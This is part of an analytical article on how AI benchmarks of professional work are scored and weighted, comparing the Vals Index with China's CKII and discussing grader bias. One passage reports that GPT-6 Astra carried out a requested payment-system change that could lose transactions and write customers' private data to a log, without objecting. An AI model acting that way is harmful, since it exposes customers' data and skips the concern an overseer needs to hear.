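The choice between these two rules matters a great deal when the rubric is long. In DAYJOB, Surge's set of 130 tasks from medicine and finance, half of the medical tasks have 48 or more requirements. 钛媒体 calculates that if a model must meet all 48 requirements, and meets each one independently 97% of the time, it completes 0.97⁴⁸, or about 23%, of the tasks. That is close to the 24.7% of medical tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 completed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed 1.2%, which by the same formula means meeting about 91% of the requirements. A difference of 6 points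 per requirement would become a twentyfold difference in completed tasks. These figures are only a rough guide because real requirements are not independent.

Partial credit is more informative for an employer who checks every report, because they can add a missing paragraph themselves. If an employer forwards reports without reading them, they need to know how often the reports are complete.

Most failures are omissions. 新智元 reports that in one set of finance tests, about 95% of the requirements models missed were absent or incomplete points, and about 5% were statements that contradicted the expected answer. On one of Surge's spreadsheet tasks, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had to list every tenant whose rent might change. It found all six whose discounts were ending but never opened the sheet showing three more who could leave early, with about $14 million of rent at stake. Any competent analyst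 would call that a mistake. But a rubric can also require something that only analysts in one country would include, and a model that leaves it out loses marks even if its report contains no errors.

Hidden tests can grade programming tasks. For other work, a professional or another language model has to compare the answer with the rubric. Professionals can recognise a good answer that the rubric's author did not foresee, but they are expensive and they disagree with each other. A model can grade thousands of reports cheaply, but its marks are only as good as the rubric. Surge reviewed some of the rubrics for GDPval, OpenAI's collection of work tasks, and judged only about 20% of them usable without changes. Surge sells expert-written tasks and evaluations, so it benefits from that conclusion.

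### GDPval and the Vals Index

GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States. Professionals write the tasks, and the model has to produce work such as engineering drawings and legal documents. 新智元 objects that the occupations include American estate agents and technicians who plan stage lighting for touring bands. Its article compares using GDPval in China to buying a machine for a factory in Suzhou because it performed well in a Broadway rehearsal room.

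The weights can favour a country too. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) combines eight benchmarks in four sectors, six of them private. Vals AI, an American testing company, averages the benchmarks within each sector and weights the sectors by their share of US GDP:

Vals Index = (8.0 × finance + 5.6 × coding + 1.2 × law + 0.5 × tax) / 15.3.

Dividing each weight by the total, 15.3, gives 52.3% for finance, 36.6% for coding, 7.8% for law and 3.3% for tax. The finance tasks include building financial models in Excel. The coding tasks include creating whole applications and moving old programs to newer languages. The law tasks involve researching cases and statutes and drafting long documents. The tax tasks involve answering questions about American corporate tax.

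Vals calls its weighting a "vast oversimplification" of how AI might affect the economy. The four sectors in its index make up only 15.3% of US GDP. 新智元 complains that the index leaves out manufacturing, which is 26.6% of China's economy and 10.5% of America's. The complaint is fair, but even in America manufacturing is larger than any of the four sectors, so the omission may have more to do with which tests Vals owns than with a preference for the American economy.

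The index also changes often. Vals removed the law sector in May 2026 because the models' scores had become too similar, and brought it back in August with different tests. It added tax in September and replaced one coding benchmark with a much harder version, which lowered the scores. Readers therefore cannot compare one model's August score with another model's November score.

### What the weights can do

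Two invented models show how weights can decide a ranking.

| Sector | Vals weight (%) | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 52.3 | 66 | 60 | 6 |
| Coding | 36.6 | 58 | 62 | −4 |
| Law | 7.8 | 55 | 62 | −7 |
| Tax | 3.3 | 55 | 62 | −7 |
| Total with Vals weights | | 61.9 | 61.0 | 0.9 |
| Total with equal weights | | 58.5 | 61.5 | −3.0 |

Model A wins by 0.9 points with the Vals weights because finance counts for more than half of the total. With equal weights, Model B wins by 3 points. If the other three sectors keep their proportions, the models tie when finance counts for about 44%. The right weights depend on the user, since a bank would weight finance heavily and a law firm would hardly care about it.

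### Two rankings in December 2026

According to 新智元, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max scored 61.66% on the Vals Index of 3 December 2026 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 60.88%. Vals had already published the same two scores on 25 November. On 4 December, a new edition of the Chinese Knowledge Work Intelligence Index (CKII) gave Qwen 44.58 points and Kimi 49.93. 新智元 concludes that an American standard has long mismeasured what Chinese AI can do at work.

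CKII has three kinds of task. Its coding tasks extend Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which a model works from a computer's command line. A program that fails a single hidden test scores zero. Its software tasks require the model to operate design programs such as SolidWorks and Photoshop. Its knowledge tasks extend GDPval with Chinese work in fields such as law, securities and auditing. Practising professionals base the tasks on their own jobs, review each other's tasks and grade the results. The scored tasks stay private, and CKII retires any that seem to have leaked or that all the main models solve.

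The company behind CKII, 智能知识 (roughly "intelligent knowledge"), runs a network of more than 100,000 experts who design tasks, label data and evaluate models. The article gives CKII's e-mail address and invites organisations to commission evaluations. The company would gain customers if Chinese employers stopped trusting foreign rankings. American evaluators have commercial interests too. Vals AI's *Methodology* states that it licenses private test data to companies, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced its backing of Vals in *Investing in Vals*. These interests are a reason to ask for the scores on each part, though they don't make any of the scores wrong.

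Both models in the reversal are Chinese, so it cannot show that American tests undervalue Chinese models as a group. To support that claim, CKII would also need to include Western models, and they would need to do worse relative to Chinese models than they do on the Vals Index.

Qwen's 0.78-point lead on the Vals Index may also be a tie. If each sector score had a standard error of 2 points, Vals's method of combining errors would give each model's total a standard error of about 1.3 points. The gap between the two models would then have a standard error of about 1.8 points, if their errors were independent. The Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE treats any gap of up to 1 point as a tie. 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) reports that Qwen4 Max (61.61), Kimi K3.1 Pro (61.46) and Tencent's Hy4 (61.01) shared first place among Chinese models in SuperCLUE's November ranking.

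Kimi's lead of 5.35 points on CKII looks more reliable, but how reliable it is depends on the number of tasks. With 200 all-or-nothing tasks, if two models each complete about half, the gap between them has a standard error of about 5 points, or somewhat less because both attempt the same tasks.

### Where the gaps come from

The tasks, weights and source documents all changed between the two rankings, as 新智元 acknowledges, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. One possible explanation, that American weights put Qwen ahead, can be checked using the scores Vals publishes for each benchmark. The table averages these scores by sector and adds Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the index.

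| Sector | Qwen4 Max (%) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (%) | Claude Fable 5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 68.8 | 65.8 | 73.5 |
| Coding | 59.9 | 64.9 | 78.2 |
| Law | 31.3 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Tax | 40.4 | 24.9 | 32.1 |
| Total with Vals weights | 61.7 | 60.9 | 70.1 |
| Total with equal weights | 50.1 | 45.0 | 52.3 |

Equal weights reversed the order of the invented models, but here they increase Qwen's lead over Kimi from 0.8 points to 5. Kimi is ahead only in coding. If the other sectors keep the same weights relative to each other, Kimi overtakes Qwen when coding makes up more than about 45% of the total weight.

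Coding may therefore explain part of the reversal. If Vals lists its results in the same order as in its formula, Kimi beat Qwen on Terminal-Bench by 63.6% to 48.5%. CKII's coding tasks extend that benchmark. If they make up a third of the CKII total, and Kimi has the same lead on them and no lead on the other tasks, it would lead by 5 points overall, almost exactly its published margin. In that case the reversal would have nothing to do with Chinese law or Chinese offices. This is only a possibility, but publishing each model's CKII score on each kind of task could settle it.

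The sector scores also make it hard to blame American rules, which are said to hold Chinese models back, for most of Claude's 8.4-point lead over Qwen on the index. Coding, which probably depends least on national rules, accounts for 6.7 points of that lead, and finance adds 2.5. Qwen outscored Claude in law and tax, the sectors where American rules matter most, which reduced the lead by 0.7 points.

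Other pairs give different results. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 54.9% on tax, well above Qwen, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 24.3%, slightly below Kimi. Qwen's lead over Claude on tax might be larger on Chinese tax questions, which the index does not include.

### One evaluator, different leaders

Even within one country, an evaluator's choices can change which model ranks first. HKU Business School's *AI Reasoning and on Chinese Tasks Takes Centre Stage* (August 2025) ranked 36 Chinese and American models on reasoning questions in Chinese. Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) beat GPT-5 by 93 points to 91.5. Each total is the unweighted average of a score for basic logic and a score for reasoning in context, which itself has four parts.

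| Part of the HKU test | Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic logic | 95 | 94 |
| Common sense | 97 | 88 |
| Academic subjects | 92 | 98 |
| Decisions under uncertainty | 88 | 88 |
| Moral questions | 87 | 83 |

GPT-5 trailed mainly because of its lower common sense score. It led by 6 points on academic subjects, the part closest to professional knowledge. If the ranking had averaged only basic logic and academic subjects, GPT-5 would have led by 96 to 93.5.

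Later that year the same laboratory tested models on harder questions in Chinese, including olympiad problems and questions that combine text and pictures. 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues (2025) concluded in *中文语境下高阶人工智能模型推理能力评测报告* that American models led overall. On the picture questions, *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues) reports 91% for GPT-5 in thinking mode and 85% for Doubao's thinking version. GPT-5 in automatic mode also scored 85%, so whether it beat or tied Doubao depended on the mode. OpenAI led either way, because its GPT-4.1 (90%) and GPT-o3 (87%) also beat Doubao.

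SuperCLUE's rankings can also support headlines about a Chinese lead, an American lead or a near tie, depending on which part of a report a journalist cites. The Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured* examines SuperCLUE's October 2024 report, which described Chinese open-source models as leading the world. Among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the Chinese ones were on average 7.14 points ahead. But OpenAI's o1-preview led in science, mathematics and the hardest reasoning tasks. In the humanities, the best Chinese models were only 0.14 points behind GPT-4o.

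Evaluators from the same country can disagree just as much. IT之家's *超GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kimi K3 came second on a test of office work from the American company Artificial Analysis, with 1543 points to Claude Fable 5's 1574. Models had to search thousands of messages and e-mails and produce spreadsheets and board presentations. By October, the same Kimi model was completing 1.2% of Surge's medical tasks. Newer rivals had appeared by then, but the two tests also cover different kinds of work. Surge's medical tasks include insurance payments and regulatory compliance, and 钛媒体 points out that national rules in these areas vary widely.

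Evaluators also choose the software around the model. In Surge's programming test, Claude, GPT and Alibaba's Qwen ran in their own developers' coding tools, while Kimi, GLM and Tencent's model ran in a third-party tool called OpenCode. Qwen 3.8 Max scored 20.6%, and the three models in OpenCode scored between 12.8% and 14.4%. Qwen may be better at programming, or its own tool may have helped. An evaluator could find out by running every model in both its developer's tool and a common one. Surge's test has only 60 tasks, each worth 1.7 points, so small differences would still mean little.

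### Whether graders favour their own side

Graders may favor the conventions of their own country, such as the order in which a legal memo presents its arguments. A model used as a grader may also give higher scores to text that resembles its own. Either bias could affect a comparison even if every task were neutral.

The crossed design can measure such preferences. Suppose a Chinese and an American grader mark the same reports, and the Chinese models lead by 3 points with the Chinese grader and trail by 1 with the American. The two results differ by 4 points, and half of that, 2 points, is the average advantage models get from a grader from their own country. This does not show which grader is right, so professionals from both countries should mark a sample without knowing which model wrote each report.

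Using several grading models from one country would help to separate the effect of national conventions from a grader's bias toward its own model family. If a Qwen grader and a Kimi grader both score reports by Chinese models above those by Western models, they may share a convention. If the Qwen grader gives higher scores only to Qwen's reports, it is probably biased toward its own family's style.

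Some rubrics reward behaviour that employers may value differently. In one of Surge's programming tasks, the user asks for a change to a payment system that could lose transactions and write customers' private data into a log. GPT-6 Astra made the change, whereas a good senior engineer would have objected first. Across the test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote working code about equally well (81.5% and 82.1%), but GPT-6 Astra scored 51.6% on questioning requests and raising objections, while the two Claude models scored about 75%. Hardly any employer would want the private data in the log, but how often an assistant should challenge a reasonable instruction depends partly on workplace custom, and a rubric from one country applies a single standard to everyone.

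### A shared core with national parts

The case for national task sets is strong. When a Chinese life insurer considers buying more shares, its manager works from a list of the insurer's holdings, its cash in transit and the limits in a Chinese regulation. A task about an American insurer's rebates doesn't test the knowledge this decision requires, even in perfect translation. 新智元 adds that Chinese companies and public institutions cannot use GPT or Claude, so they have to choose among Chinese models. For that choice, a ranking like CKII is more useful than the Vals Index, provided its tasks resemble their own work.

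But a national set alone, like a Chinese licensing examination, cannot show which group of models is stronger in general. If CKII became the standard in China and the Vals Index in America, each country could claim that its own ranking was the realistic one, and nobody could tell whether their models differed in ability or only in local knowledge.

A better benchmark would have a common core and a part for each country, and every model would attempt every part. The core would use invented companies, and its documents would include any rules the model needs. For example, a model might have to find the errors in a set of accounts under a two-page accounting standard that exists nowhere else. The documents would be available in Chinese and English. The national parts would leave the rules out, so that the model has to know or find them, and would pair similar jobs, such as calculating an investment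 limit for a Chinese insurer and a rebate for an American one.

Suppose the Chinese models trail by 2 points on the core, lead by 5 on the Chinese part and trail by 7 on the American part. If all three parts use a comparable scale and the core favours neither side, the Chinese models' home bonus is 5 − (−2) = 7 points and the Western models' is −2 − (−7) = 5. The core serves the same purpose as the third country's examination, but the benchmark's designers control what it contains. They can still favour one country by mistake, for example by having an invented company follow American accounting conventions, so professionals from both countries should write and review the core together.

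As with local and universal questions, the evaluator should publish a separate score for each part so that employers can choose their own weights. The main obstacle is cost. With 200 tasks in each part, the experts would have to write 600 tasks and their rubrics, ten times as many tasks as in Surge's programming test.
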